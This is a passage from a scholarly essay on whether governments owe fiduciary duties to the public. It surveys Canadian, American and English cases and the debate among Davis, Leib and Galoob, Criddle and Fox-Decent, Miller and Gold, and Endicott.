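It is also difficult to find a class with an exclusive claim to the government's loyalty, because the government must act for all citizens. McLachlin required the interest at stake to be a specific private-law entitlement that is already complete and does not depend on what the government does next. Access to a benefit scheme is not enough. The government must also control the interest roughly as a manager does. Otherwise, she thought, fiduciary duties would arise "in most day to day government functions" and make it almost impossible for the government to act for the general good.

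Two earlier cases show what kind of interest would be enough to support a fiduciary duty. In *Guerin* (1984), the Crown was managing land in which an Indigenous people had an interest that neither Parliament nor the executive had created. In *Authorson*, the Crown was managing money that already belonged to disabled veterans when it took charge.

The nursing-home residents had nothing comparable. Their frailty did not come from their relationship with Alberta, and most could still manage their own affairs or had guardians to do it for them. Under the legislation, the province had to provide care but did not promise to put residents first. Alberta had also set the maximum charge by regulation, and Canadian courts have consistently refused to find a fiduciary duty in lawmaking.

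The court struck out the fiduciary claim, along with claims for negligence and bad faith. It allowed the residents to go to trial on their claims that Alberta had unjustly enriched itself at their expense and that the charges breached their equality rights under the Canadian Charter. They could still try to get the money back, but on grounds unrelated to loyalty. The Banabans had similarly lost on the trust and won on the contract. An email to restitution scholars that day, *New case from Supreme Court of Canada* (2011), called the judgment "brief but important" and noted its general scepticism about fiduciary duties owed by the Crown.

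### How much of the theory survives

On a narrow reading, the ruling does not affect the theory, because it concerned one group's claim for money. Courts enforce the duties Criddle describes mainly through judicial review, in which they set a bad decision aside and usually award no damages. McLachlin herself said that judicial review was the proper place to complain of bad faith in the use of discretion. Fox-Decent's account of legitimate power also does not depend on whether a pensioner can sue for compensation.

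But the Supreme Court of Canada went further than the case required. The residents claimed a duty to 12,500 people, and McLachlin answered that "no fiduciary duty is owed to the public as a whole". If Finn's premise is a statement about enforceable law, this contradicts it, at least in Canada. She took part of her reasoning from Finn himself. Governments spend most of their time mediating between interests, and Finn had written in a 1989 essay that the function of the fiduciary principle "is not to mediate between interests" but to make one side's interests paramount.

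This reasoning has a weak point, because a trustee who invests for a widow and her children also mediates between interests, and he is clearly a fiduciary. He must put the family ahead of himself and outsiders, but he does not have to favor the widow over the children. If all Albertans are the beneficiaries, the province could owe each of them impartiality without promising to put any of them first.

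This reply helps the theory more than it would have helped the residents, who wanted a charge set in their best interests. An impartial trustee would have owed them only a fair weighing of their interests against those of taxpayers and other patients, which is not far from what judicial review already offered. The ruling therefore seriously weakens the claim that government is a fiduciary in the full private-law sense, subject to the usual remedies. It does little to weaken the use of the comparison to explain why officials must give reasons and treat people even-handedly.

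Later Canadian decisions have kept the test strict. In *Manitoba Metis Federation v Canada* (2013), the Métis complained about how the Crown had distributed land that the Manitoba Act of 1870 promised to their children. The Supreme Court held that the Act showed an intention to benefit the children, but no undertaking to put their interests ahead of other aims, such as settlement and the railway. In *Scott v Canada* (2017), British Columbia's Court of Appeal struck out a claim by injured veterans who complained that a new compensation scheme was less generous than the old pensions. In *Ontario v Restoule* (2024), the Supreme Court found no fiduciary duty in a treaty promise to increase the annual payments to the Anishinaabe, which had been $4 a person since 1875.

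The exception for Indigenous land still applies. In *Southwind v Canada* (2021), the Supreme Court ordered a reassessment of the compensation due to a First Nation whose reserve had been flooded for a hydroelectric project. The Métis and the Anishinaabe also won their cases, but under a different doctrine, the honour of the Crown. It requires the Crown to carry out its solemn promises to Indigenous peoples diligently, but not to put anyone's interests first. The Métis got a declaration that the Crown had failed in that duty, 143 years after Parliament passed the Act.

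## 2014: The objection that the duty is indeterminate

In 2011, the Supreme Court of Canada denied that a government owes a fiduciary duty to the whole public, largely because a government has to divide its loyalty among people with opposed interests. In *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government*, the American law professor Seth Davis (2014) built a general case against treating government as a fiduciary on a similar worry. He was answering scholars who hoped that fiduciary duties would help courts deal with faction, in which groups use legislatures and agencies for their own ends. One of them, Theodore Rave, wanted judges to strike down electoral maps that legislators draw to protect their own seats. Davis thinks such proposals have problems of fit, intent and function.

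### Fit, intent and function

The problem of fit makes the duty indeterminate. On Davis's account, a private fiduciary serves a discrete class of beneficiaries whose demands reduce to a discrete maximand, a single quantity the fiduciary is supposed to maximize. The trustees of a pension fund, for example, know who its members are and that they want the best return available at a sensible level of risk, so a court can compare what the trustees did with that aim. A politician, by contrast, serves everybody, and the public wants safer streets, lower taxes, shorter hospital queues and cleaner rivers, with no agreed rate for trading one against another.

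The problem of intent is whether anyone with the authority to impose the duty did so. If the framers of the US Constitution or Congress had decided that officials should answer in court as trustees do, judges would have to find a way to apply the duty, however awkward it was. Davis argues that neither did. (A later section covers the dispute over what the framers believed.) On function, he argues that fiduciary government has worked badly where American courts have tried it.

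Davis sums up the difficulty as a dilemma. If the comparison with private law is very general, it requires only that officials act for the public, carefully and without favouritism. It then restates the problems of public law, because the hard part was always deciding what acting for the public requires. If the comparison brings in definite rules from private law, those rules would decide cases, but he thinks they would put unworkable constraints on political decisions.

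### Fares or taxes

Suppose a city authority has 10 million to spare. It can cut bus fares, which would save 400,000 riders 25 each, or cut a local tax, which would save 200,000 taxpayers 50 each. Suppose also that no rider pays the tax. The officials could try to maximize any of several things.

| Quantity to maximize | Fare cut | Tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| Total saving | 10 million | 10 million |
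| Number of people who gain | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Gain per person | 25 | 50 |

Both cuts produce the same total gain, but the fare cut helps more people while the tax cut gives each person who benefits more. An economist might suggest maximizing welfare, since 25 may matter more to a low-paid cleaner than 50 does to the owner of a large house. That may well be the best approach, but it requires deciding how much extra weight to give poorer people, which political parties contest at elections.

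The duty of loyalty would stop the authority from cutting fares because its chairman owns shares in the bus company, or from cutting the tax to reward the districts that voted for the ruling party. In *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, Criddle and Fox-Decent base this duty on a "criterion of legitimacy", which requires that the state's actions can always be interpreted as taken on behalf of everyone subject to its power. Both plans pass this test, because the authority can tell taxpayers that cheaper buses mean emptier roads, and it can tell riders that a lower tax keeps employers in the city.

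The duty of care requires the officials to check their figures and consider alternatives, such as splitting the money. Sometimes this settles the matter. If nobody had noticed that the fare cut would cost the city a large government grant, as a fare cut did in London in 1981, a court could send the decision back. But officials who have taken care and got the figures right still have to choose between the options.

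The duty of impartiality seems more promising, because the plans benefit different people. *The Constitution was adopted amid a belief*, from the Independence Institute, a think tank in Colorado, describes it as a duty not to treat people differently without reasonable cause. It reports that this duty supports the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against racial segregation in the schools of Washington, D.C., because skin color is no reasonable cause for treating pupils differently. The same reasoning would forbid a fare cut for white riders only, but not one for all riders, since wanting more people to take the bus is an ordinary reason to help bus passengers. Trust law does not require equal shares, and no city budgets that way. If impartiality did require them, the authority would have to reject both plans and pay about 16.67 to each of the 600,000 people.

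Together, the duties rule out corrupt, careless and discriminatory versions of both plans, but they do not determine which of the honest versions to adopt. This is the general side of Davis's dilemma.

A more specific duty would choose. If the taxpayers are the beneficiaries because the money came from them, the fare cut is a gift at their expense, which is roughly how the Court of Appeal saw Birmingham's free bus travel. But then the court has decided the case by picking the beneficiary, and nothing in trust law told it to pick taxpayers over passengers.

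The strict no-conflict rule would cause even more trouble. Members of the authority who pay the tax have a personal interest in cutting it, and those who take the bus have one in cheaper fares. In private law a possible conflict is enough for a breach, so most members could not vote without authorization. Public ethics rules usually avoid this problem by making an exception for interests that an official shares with much of the population. That exception is sensible, but it was made for government and does not come from private law.

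### What happened when American law tried it

Davis draws his evidence about function from federal law. Prosecutors can charge officials with fraud for depriving the public of its "intangible right of honest services", and federal courts have said that elected officials generally owe the electorate a fiduciary duty. He has little objection to prosecutors using this charge against plain self-dealing, because bribery is widely condemned and only the Justice Department can bring a case, which spares officials a large number of private lawsuits.

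In the 1970s, however, the department began to prosecute more abstract breaches of duty. In *United States v Mandel*, as Davis describes it, an appeal court held that the governor of Maryland could be liable for promoting legislation that helped his friends in the racetrack business. Prosecutors had not shown that he had a direct interest in the business, let alone that his friends had bribed him. The law professor John Coffee objected that political patronage could hardly count as a fraud on the public when it had been an open part of American politics since at least Andrew Jackson's time. In *Skilling v United States* (2010), the Supreme Court confined the offence to bribes and kickbacks, to avoid the objection that a broader offence would be unconstitutionally vague.

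Davis's best evidence is that courts had declared a fiduciary duty to the electorate but could not say clearly what it prohibited once they went beyond bribery. He admits that the rule against vague laws in *Skilling* applies only to criminal law. A civil duty can be much vaguer, and the private duty of loyalty often is. But he thinks many of the objections to the broad prosecutions also apply to civil claims, because judges would still be supervising government with very little text to guide them.

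The STOCK Act of 2012 made clear that the ban on insider trading covers members of Congress and other federal officials, and required them to disclose more about their finances. Congress postponed the reporting requirements three times, and a federal court temporarily blocked the Act on privacy grounds. Davis also expected trouble over which information is "material", since officials hear market-moving news all day and could be liable for passing on a tip. Congress chose this duty itself, so the problem of intent does not arise. The difficulties he lists are real, but most could arise under any strict disclosure law, so they are weak evidence that loyalty to the public has no definite meaning.

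His longest example is the trust relationship between the United States and Native American tribes, which Chief Justice John Marshall compared to that between a guardian and a ward. When the government manages a tribe's land or money, it looks much like an ordinary trustee. According to testimony to the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs, the Supreme Court said in *Seminole Nation v United States* (1942) that it should judge the government's conduct "by the most exacting fiduciary standards".

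Later courts, like the English judges in *Kinloch*, have wanted something more definite than the word "trust". The ALI Adviser's *Section 10 Breach of Trust Claims* (2021) gives the example of individual Indians who sue the government for mismanaging timber on land it holds in trust for them. They cannot get damages under the General Allotment Act alone, because that Act only lets the government hold title to the land and imposes no enforceable duty to manage the timber. The Supreme Court allowed such a claim in *United States v Mitchell* (1983) because other statutes had put the government in charge of the timber.

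Davis is most struck by *United States v Jicarilla Apache Nation* (2011). The tribe accused the government of mismanaging its trust funds and asked to see related documents containing legal advice. A private beneficiary can often see the advice a trustee received on running the trust, but the Supreme Court refused to apply that rule because the government must represent many competing public interests. To Davis, this suggests that the Court is reluctant to treat the government as a conventional fiduciary even when it manages someone else's property.

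The example proves less than he wants. The tribe was a definite beneficiary with its own money in the fund, so the fiduciary model fit. Handing over the documents would not have stopped the government from governing. Because the Court declined to apply a fiduciary rule, rather than applying it and finding that it failed, *Jicarilla* is good evidence that judges are reluctant to enforce these duties but much weaker evidence that the duties are unworkable.

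### Private fiduciaries without a maximand

Davis also oversimplifies private law, since the trustee for the widow and her children has no single objective to maximize either. Miller and Gold (2015), in *Fiduciary Governance*, quote Fox-Decent's answer to this problem, which is that loyalty in such cases becomes "duties of fairness and reasonableness".

Many family trusts are even less determinate. A parent may leave money to trustees to share out among her descendants as they think fit. These trustees have no single quantity to maximize, and no grandchild can insist on a particular sum. The private law scholar Lionel Smith, whom Miller and Gold also quote, says such trustees need not do what they think best for any particular person, but must use the power in the way that best fulfils its purpose. A court will step in if they act dishonestly or overlook something important, but it is reluctant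 to choose the shares for them.

So a duty can be fully fiduciary and still leave the main choice open, and the maximand argument fails as a general claim about private law. Davis can fall back on a narrower point. The parent chose who was in the family trust and usually gave the trustees some idea of what she wanted. Nobody chose the population of a city in that way, and its members disagree about what the city should be doing. (Davis returned to this disagreement in a 2018 chapter, which the next section covers.)

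Miller and Gold try to explain fiduciary duty without requiring beneficiaries. They distinguish a service mandate, under which a fiduciary acts for specific people, from a governance mandate, under which she advances an abstract purpose. Charitable trustees have a governance mandate, and their trust fails if a court finds that the donor meant it for specific people. Miller and Gold think most public offices have a similar mandate. Judges are a persuasive example. A judge must be neutral between the litigants, so it is odd to call her loyal to them, but it makes sense to say that she serves legality and justice.

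The account works well for an agency with one clear purpose, but in that case the statute already settles the matter. An authority created by statute to provide cheap public transport should probably cut fares, but it would have to obey the statute even if nobody had ever called it a fiduciary.

Most city governments want both good transport and low taxes, and nobody has told them which comes first. Miller and Gold accept that a fiduciary can't be fair to two purposes in the way she can be fair to two people. They propose instead that she serve all her purposes honestly and not knowingly harm some by disregarding them. Under this standard, a city that has thought properly about both purposes could choose either plan. Miller and Gold say that the problem of identifying whom a legislator serves "does not disappear" on their approach, though they think it matters in a different way. In the fares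 case, the disagreement about whom the city serves becomes a disagreement about which purpose comes first.

### Translating the duties

Leib, Ponet and Serota had raised similar doubts a year before Davis, in *Translating Fiduciary Principles Into Public Law* (2013). They agree that politicians are fiduciaries but argue, against Rave's plan for electoral maps, that private duties must be translated for public life rather than simply copied.

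Their example is Assemblywoman X, who represents District 77 in the New York State Assembly and votes on the district's boundaries. She looks like a fiduciary for her district, which elected her. She is probably also one for the whole state, since she helps pass its budget and criminal laws, and perhaps sometimes for the nation, if her vote could affect a presidential election. They think a strong tradition in political philosophy supports putting the state ahead of her district when the two conflict. If she sincerely believes a map is good for New York, it is hard to call her vote for it self-dealing merely because the map also helps her keep her seat.

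Copying company law faithfully would not help Rave either. A director's conflict does not invalidate a transaction if he discloses it and a majority of the disinterested directors approve. None of the Assembly's 149 other members shares the same direct interest in District 77, so their votes would cure the conflict, and the governor's approval might cure it again. The constitutions also give legislators the job of drawing districts, much as a company's charter can let directors vote on their own pay. The three scholars suggest that the real trouble is that members of the same political party protect one another, and private law has no category for political parties.

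Translation means working out who has power over whom in a particular political relationship and fitting the duty and its enforcement to that relationship. Judges need not enforce the duty, since elections, newspapers and watchdog groups also police officials. Translation avoids the unworkable rules in Davis's dilemma, but it makes the theory much less of a shortcut, because the translator needs a view of how politics ought to work before she starts. Leib, Ponet and Serota say they lack the space to develop a translation for electoral maps. Without one, it is hard to know whether their method would yield a definite duty or just another list of things for legislators to consider.

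### Does a duty that only sets limits add anything to judicial review?

Defenders can accept that the fiduciary duty does not settle the choice between fares and taxes. Criddle's account of agencies leaves officials plenty of choice, and this is not a defect. A duty can limit what officials may do without determining every decision, just as a speed limit restricts how fast people drive but not where they go.

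But the law already has these limits. An English court can overturn a decision that officials made for an improper purpose, with bias, or without considering something they had to consider. An American court can overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary or capricious, and the Constitution forbids racial discrimination. These rules cover the chairman's shares, the grant that nobody noticed and the fare cut for white riders. It is hard to think of a version of either plan that the fiduciary duties would forbid but ordinary judicial review would allow.

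Criddle also claims that the fiduciary model explains the existing rules of administrative law and offers a blueprint for reform. The explanation has some value, because it gives a single reason for rules that otherwise look unrelated. But it fits too many outcomes, as it did with *Chevron*. *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, a later critique that builds on Davis's, notes that scholars have used fiduciary ideas both to justify the 1954 school desegregation ruling and to rein in the nondelegation doctrine, and argues that such convenience should make readers wary. *Fiduciary Creep* (2020) observes that the politics of this scholarship seem to have drifted from right to left after Donald Trump's election. Both points suggest that the duty puts few limits on the people who argue from it, though they don't prove that it is empty, since people of all parties also appeal to fairness.

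The reforms need arguments that do not rely on comparing agencies to trustees. Criddle argues for wider standing on the ground that some people cannot protect themselves through politics, and this argument would be just as good without the comparison. In a later article, Davis allowed that thinking about the state in private-law terms can help keep it under the rule of law, but held that private law cannot by itself settle the moral problems it contains.

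Davis is therefore right about choices between honest policies, where a fiduciary duty adds almost nothing to judicial review. He is less convincing about officials who enrich themselves. He argues that one can oppose corruption without any fiduciary theory, because corruption gives some citizens unequal access to power, drowns out others' speech, wastes money and discourages people from voting. These are true, but they don't determine who should get the minister's 30,000 profit on the public field. A court could declare her purchase unlawful on judicial review, but the field now belongs to an innocent buyer, and the declaration would not by itself make her pay anything back. The no-profit rule would make her give up the profit without requiring anyone to decide what the public wants.

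## 2016 to 2018: The objection that public duties are not built like fiduciary duties

Davis objected in 2014 that a fiduciary duty to the public would leave officials' hardest choices open. Later critics raised a more basic doubt about whether public duties are the right kind of duty to be fiduciary. In *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016), Leib and Galoob argued that fiduciary duties, like the duties of friendship, depend on why a person acts as well as what the person does, and that only some public duties share this feature. For example, a man who visits a sick friend only because he hopes to inherit from him is not being a good friend, however often he visits, whereas a driver who parks legally only because she fears a fine has done everything the parking rules require.

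Leib had helped to develop the theory, and neither man was hostile to it. They set aside the familiar arguments about who the beneficiaries of government are. They wanted a test that would show where fiduciary ideas could and could not work in public law.

### Deliberation, conscientiousness and robustness

The test is whether a public duty shares three features that Leib and Galoob find in private fiduciary duties. Other legal duties may have one or two of these features, but Leib and Galoob think only fiduciary duties have all three.

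*Deliberation* means that the duty governs how a fiduciary thinks as well as what she does. Leib and Galoob give the example of a surgeon who has botched a certain tendon operation every time she has tried it. The operation injures 30 per cent of patients even when done correctly. This time she guesses the correct tendon by luck and operates perfectly, but her patient is among the 30 per cent. Criminal law would not punish her, because it considers incompetence or malice only when they show in a person's actions. Leib and Galoob call this the manifestation requirement, and they think fiduciary duties have no such requirement. If the surgeon is a fiduciary, her careless thinking breached her duty, and would have even if the patient had gone home healthy.

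In a nastier version of the story, the surgeon dislikes the patient and plans to cut the wrong tendon. She writes the plan in her notebook and stamps the page with a seal she uses only for plans she is fully committed to. She hasn't yet done enough to be guilty of an attempted crime, but Leib and Galoob think she has already betrayed the patient. On their account, a fiduciary can breach her duty through bad reasoning alone, even if it never affects her conduct.

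*Conscientiousness* means acting for the right kind of reason. Suppose a trustee thinks carefully about his beneficiary's interests and serves them well because she belongs to the same demanding religion as he does. Leib and Galoob would say he is loyal to the religion and that she benefits by coincidence. Contract and criminal law don't require the right kind of reason. A merchant who delivers on time only to protect his reputation has performed his contract, and someone who refrains from murder only for fear of prison has obeyed the law.

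*Robustness* means that the duty changes with the beneficiary's needs, so the fiduciary has to keep finding out what those needs are. Medical researchers who test for malaria in parts of Africa often also see the parasite that causes schistosomiasis under the microscope. If a patient had signed a form saying the study covers only malaria, the form would probably protect a researcher from a claim in contract. But if she were a fiduciary, she would have to tell the patient what she saw and provide treatment, and she could not avoid this duty by deliberately not looking.

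### Judges, agencies and states

Judges pass the test easily. Leib and Galoob imagine a judge who agrees, as a favor to a colleague, to "help" a defendant charged with possessing a gun. Months later she reduces the charge, which happens to be the correct decision. She has still broken the rules of judicial conduct, which require her to be objective and open-minded, because she would have ruled the same way whatever the law and the evidence were. Two well-known theories of judging have trouble explaining what she did wrong, because they assess judges by their decisions, and hers may meet both theories' standards. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted judges to reach the morally best interpretation of existing law, and Richard Posner, a federal judge, wanted them to reach the result with the best consequences.

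Agencies are a harder case. Suppose a statute favors granting relief to most applicants, and an agency decides each application by rolling two dice, refusing if the total is a prime number and granting relief otherwise. About 58 per cent of applicants succeed. The results fit the statute, but Leib and Galoob think the policy is plainly illegitimate because nobody considers anyone's case. The law professor Adrian Vermeule thinks an agency should deliberate only as long as the benefits of doing so exceed the costs, and may choose at random when it has run out of reasons to prefer one option. Leib and Galoob disagree but do not claim to have refuted him. They call it an open question whether a fiduciary theory of agencies can work, because the answer depends on whether officials must justify every use of power or only produce good results.

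Their best evidence that American agencies must act for the right reasons is *Michigan v EPA* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency had decided to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants without considering the cost. The agency's separate analysis put the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the benefits at between $37 billion and $90 billion, but the Supreme Court still struck the rule down because it would uphold the decision only on the grounds the agency had relied on. However, those grounds were the agency's official, published reasons. The Court did not ask what agency staff privately hoped to achieve, a distinction that Criddle and Fox-Decent would soon rely on heavily.

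Leib and Galoob concluded that international law fails the test. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), Criddle and Fox-Decent had explained international law by arguing that states are fiduciaries for their own people and, in some matters, for everyone. Leib and Galoob's counterexample is a state that refuses to extradite anyone to a neighboring country in order to please that country's enemy. Its officials do not know that the neighbor tortures prisoners. The state has complied with the UN Torture Convention, but its motive had nothing to do with the people it protected. Leib and Galoob argue that a fiduciary theory would have to condemn the state for using those people as a means to an end.

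They think international law is right to ignore motives. A state's motives are hard to establish, and states that disagree about nearly everything can still agree to stop torturing people. Human rights campaigners also regularly appeal to a government's concern for its reputation, which would make little sense if a state had to be sincere to comply.

### Does private law care about motives?

Criddle and Fox-Decent replied in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* that the test fails even in private law. The no-conflict and no-profit rules are central to fiduciary law, and neither depends on the fiduciary's motives. The trustee who bought Ana and Ben's field would owe the 30,000 even if he had deliberated carefully, cared only about their interests and stayed informed about their needs. If a duty needed Leib and Galoob's three features to be fiduciary, the best-known fiduciary duties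 would not qualify.

Criddle and Fox-Decent also deny that the religious trustee has done anything wrong. As long as he serves his beneficiary properly, the law doesn't care whether he acts from religious solidarity, fear of being sued or hope of heaven. They rely here on Kant's distinction between law and ethics, on which the state can force people to behave in certain ways but cannot force them to be virtuous. Leib and Galoob had thought that almost all fiduciary scholars could accept the three features. The reply names several who could not, including the economists of law who see fiduciary duties as standard contract terms that protect people from self-dealing. (Galoob and Leib had also offered the example of a hedge fund run by software, which a later section discusses.)

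Criddle and Fox-Decent's reply is correct about the strict rules, but those rules show only that good motives do not excuse a fiduciary. They leave open whether bad motives can condemn one, and Leib and Galoob have some authority for thinking that they can. In *Stone v Ritter* (2006), which they cite, the Delaware Supreme Court said that a director may lack good faith if he deliberately pursues some aim other than the company's good. A court cannot apply that standard without asking what the director's purpose was. Criddle and Fox-Decent therefore go too far when they call a fiduciary's motivations irrelevant, and they accept in the same reply that courts ask whether a fiduciary acted carefully and in good faith.

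But *Stone* concerns a director who acts, or who deliberately fails to do something he knows he must. Leib and Galoob need more than that, because they claim that bad reasoning is a breach even when it never affects conduct. In their closest example, a Delaware case, directors breached their duty by secretly attempting a merger that never took place, but an attempt is itself conduct. It is also hard to see what a court could order against the surgeon with the notebook, since she has made no profit and caused no loss, and there is no transaction to set aside. A court might remove a trustee who had written such a note, but mainly to protect the beneficiaries from what he might do next.

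The legal materials support Criddle and Fox-Decent more than Leib and Galoob. In private law, courts sometimes consider a fiduciary's purpose, but usually to decide whether something she did was a breach. Leib and Galoob admit that fiduciary law rarely makes their three features explicit. Since the test does not describe private law accurately, a branch of public law that fails it might still be fiduciary.

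Criddle and Fox-Decent do think that fiduciaries must deliberate. In public law, they say, this means giving reasons openly and letting an independent body test them. International human rights law often works this way. A court first asks whether the state has restricted a right, and then whether it can justify the restriction as a proportionate means to a public end. Even the law on torture is partly about how governments reach decisions. In *Agiza v Sweden*, as they describe it, the UN Committee Against Torture held that a state can breach the ban on deporting people to face torture even if the person is never tortured, because the wrong lies in disregarding the risk. In *Suresh v Canada*, the Supreme Court of Canada sided with a man facing deportation because the government had not disclosed its case in time for him to answer it.

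These decisions are good evidence against the claim that human rights law is mainly concerned with results. They are weaker evidence that states are fiduciaries, because a duty to give public reasons and have them reviewed is close to what judicial review already requires, and judges developed most of that without calling anyone a trustee.

### Serving beneficiaries and serving the public

Endicott objects to the comparison on the basis of whom a fiduciary serves, whereas Leib and Galoob had focused on how a fiduciary thinks. He contrasts two accounts of what it means to hold public power in trust. Under the Fiduciary Principle, which he attributes to the theory's defenders, officials and agencies must use their power altruistically in the interests of a beneficiary or a class of beneficiaries, as a trustee does. Under his own Responsible Government Principle, they must use it for the public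 good.

Endicott uses a public museum to illustrate how public duties differ from fiduciary duties. The people who work there have to put their own interests aside, but the museum itself does not, because its interest is the public interest. The self-denial that Birks thought was special to fiduciaries therefore does not apply to the museum. A trustee also deals directly with beneficiaries, such as a widow and her children, whereas a public agency serves a community, and people benefit by belonging to it.

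Endicott doesn't think trust in the ordinary sense is enough to make a relationship fiduciary. Nobody could drive to work without trusting other drivers, and the law of negligence supports that trust, but other drivers are not fiduciaries. He tests the two principles against several public duties.

#### Floods and emergency calls

In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), a public flood-control board tried to stop a flood on Mr Kent's farm, but worked so carelessly that the farm stayed under water for six months. Competent work would have cleared the flood within days. The House of Lords held that the board did not have to compensate him because, although it had a duty not to make the flood worse, negligence law did not require it to take reasonable care to make it better.

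A trustee who carelessly left trust land under water for six months would expect to pay for the damage. Endicott thinks the courts were right to treat the board differently. If the board had to compensate every landowner it failed to help, it would have to spend more on training and supervision or in effect insure each owner, and it might then respond to fewer floods.

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), where the police had carelessly failed to protect a victim who had called the emergency number. Lord Toulson did not think the public should have to pay compensation for harm done by a third party whenever a protective service failed. Endicott reads the case to mean that the police owe their duty to prevent crime to the public, not to each potential victim. English law makes exceptions for public employees with a professional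 role, such as teachers and educational psychologists, whose careless failure to help someone can lead to liability. Endicott suggests that their position is more like a fiduciary's.

Defenders of the theory can reply that both cases concern damages for negligence, while they mostly want courts to enforce public fiduciary duties through judicial review. The board might still have had to treat Mr Kent fairly when it decided whose land to protect. English courts are also generally reluctant to make people pay for failing to help others. If one of Mr Kent's neighbors had tried to stop the flood and done it just as badly, the neighbor would not have been liable either. But this rather supports Endicott, because the courts treated the board like a neighbor and not like a trustee. The two cases are good evidence that agencies are not fiduciaries in the full private-law sense, though they could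 be consistent with a looser analogy.

#### Torture and welfare

Every official has an absolute duty not to torture people. Endicott points out that an official can comply with this duty without any concern for the person he might have tortured, just as an ordinary citizen can comply with the law against assault. Criddle and Fox-Decent compare the ban on torture to the strict no-conflict rule, since neither allows exceptions for good intentions. The comparison doesn't explain much, because a stranger has the same duty and nobody thinks he is a fiduciary. Endicott accepts that the duty not to deport people to places where they are likely to face torture is closer to a trustee's duty, because it requires a state to protect someone from harm by others.

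A similar distinction applies to welfare benefits. If a statute entitles a person to a fixed benefit, the department owes her the money. If officials have discretion over whether to house a homeless family, they must use it for the family's sake, and Endicott calls this duty "quasi-fiduciary". But the duty depends on the family's need and on what the community can afford, and another person's need does not by itself make anyone a trustee.

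These examples show that public duties are very mixed. That does not by itself refute the theory, because private fiduciaries have mixed duties too. A solicitor is his client's fiduciary, but he also has an ordinary duty not to punch her, as Endicott acknowledges. The mixture does, however, undermine the hope that a single fiduciary duty explains all the others.

#### The would-be murderer

The police should meet a would-be murderer's plans with "utter hostility". Endicott thinks it makes no sense to call him a beneficiary of their efforts to stop or arrest him, even if they are also protecting everyone else.

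This example is less damaging than it looks, because one can oppose a person's plans and still owe him a good deal. A trustee can take a beneficiary to court for stealing from the trust, but must still treat the thief as a beneficiary in other respects. Endicott agrees that the police likewise have to protect the murderer from a lynch mob. Once the murderer is in prison, the authorities are responsible for his food and safety, and Endicott regards some of these responsibilities as fiduciary.

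The murderer's trial is a bigger problem for the theory. He has an interest in being acquitted, but the jury should give it no weight, even as one interest among many. It must acquit him if the prosecution fails to prove its case, but not because acquittal benefits him. A trustee who treated a beneficiary's interests as irrelevant to a decision about her would be in breach of duty. Someone who thinks the jury is a fiduciary would have to say that it serves justice, or the public as a whole, rather than the defendant.

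### What officials owe their own agencies

Endicott concedes that officials owe full fiduciary duties to the agencies they work for. A curator who rents out the museum's galleries for private profit should have to hand over the money, for the same reason that a company's agent would, and the museum is the proper claimant. In his words, these are "not fiduciary duties of government, they are fiduciary duties to the government".

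This matters for the minister who bought the public field, since her 30,000 profit was the one point on which fiduciary duty seemed to add something to judicial review. Endicott would also make her give up the profit, but to the state, because she was its agent and the field belonged to it. His account therefore explains the theory's best example without treating the public as her beneficiary. It does rely on someone in government being willing to claim the money from her, which may be awkward while she is still in charge.

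Agencies can also owe fiduciary duties to particular people. A doctor in a public hospital has the same duties to her patients as one in a private hospital. An official may manage property for someone who cannot manage it himself, and the state may take responsibility for a child with no family to care for her. Endicott thinks these duties are common, important and badly neglected by legal scholars. They arise because the community has a good reason to give certain people's interests special protection. Canadian courts had recognized similar duties when the Crown managed Indigenous land or disabled veterans' money.

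People in general are not in Ana and Ben's position. A trustee who steals from Ana and Ben's trust violates their rights, but a police chief who steals police equipment violates the rights of the police force, and no resident can demand her share of what he returns. As Endicott says, the citizens of France cannot wind up France, as Ana and Ben could do with their trust if they both agreed.

### Can a fiduciary serve a purpose?

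Fox-Decent's definition of fiduciary duty as fidelity to a purpose could avoid this objection, and so could Miller and Gold's governance mandates, which need no beneficiaries. If these accounts are right, it does not matter that citizens are unlike Ana and Ben.

Private law supports them more than Endicott allows. In a charitable trust for the relief of poverty, no poor person owns a share of the fund, and the poor of the district cannot collectively wind up the trust. A thief who steals from the fund has not violated the property rights of everyone it might have helped. Nearly everything Endicott says about citizens and France is also true of the poor and this charity, yet its trustees are certainly fiduciaries. His contrasts show that the public is unlike the beneficiaries of a family trust, but not that it falls outside fiduciary law.

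The difficulty for Miller and Gold is specifying which purpose a government serves. An official might enforce the fishing laws or run a museum, but only the public good is general enough to cover everything a state does. A theory that requires governments to be faithful to the public good is the Responsible Government Principle under a fiduciary label, so the reply concedes Endicott's case on this point.

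Endicott answers Miller, who describes public officials as acting under mandates on other people's behalf, by saying that a mandate is fiduciary only if it involves concern for beneficiaries like a good trustee's. The charity for the poor fits this requirement only with some stretching, because its trustees owe loyalty to the relief of poverty and not to any definite person. Endicott is more convincing when he adds that public authorities often have to decide for themselves what counts as the public good. Trustees of a fund for the poor may not decide that a bridge would be a better use of the money, but public authorities decided to build a railway bridge and later two road bridges across the Firth of Forth in Scotland, when they could reasonably have spent the money on something else.

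The reply therefore works better for some public bodies than for others. The flood board was fairly close to a charity, since a statute had given it a job and it could not spend its budget on unrelated purposes. A fiduciary account of such a board is plausible, although courts would stop unrelated spending anyway because the statute did not authorize it. A national parliament has no settlor to tell its members how to use their power. It chooses many of its own purposes, and different parties win elections by promising different ones. Its members may still have to avoid bribes and conflicts of interest.

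### Davis on borrowing from private law

Fox-Decent's move from persons to purposes illustrates a general pattern that Davis describes in *The Private Law State*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*. In 2014 Davis had argued that defenders of fiduciary government faced a choice between empty principles and unworkable rules, but here he describes something more like a sliding scale. The rules of private law fit worse the more closely public law copies them, while relying more on general ideas such as loyalty leaves more questions unsettled. A duty to serve a purpose fits government better than a duty to serve beneficiaries, and for that reason it gives less guidance about what governments should do.

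Private fiduciary rules are hard to copy into public law because they depend on the legal system around them. Company directors with a conflict of interest can pass the decision to colleagues who have none. By analogy, legislators could pass the drawing of electoral districts to a commission. Davis doubts that the commission would work as well, because this solution developed in company law alongside rules on who can sue and what a court can order. Even if legislators resemble directors, the remedy may not transfer to public law.

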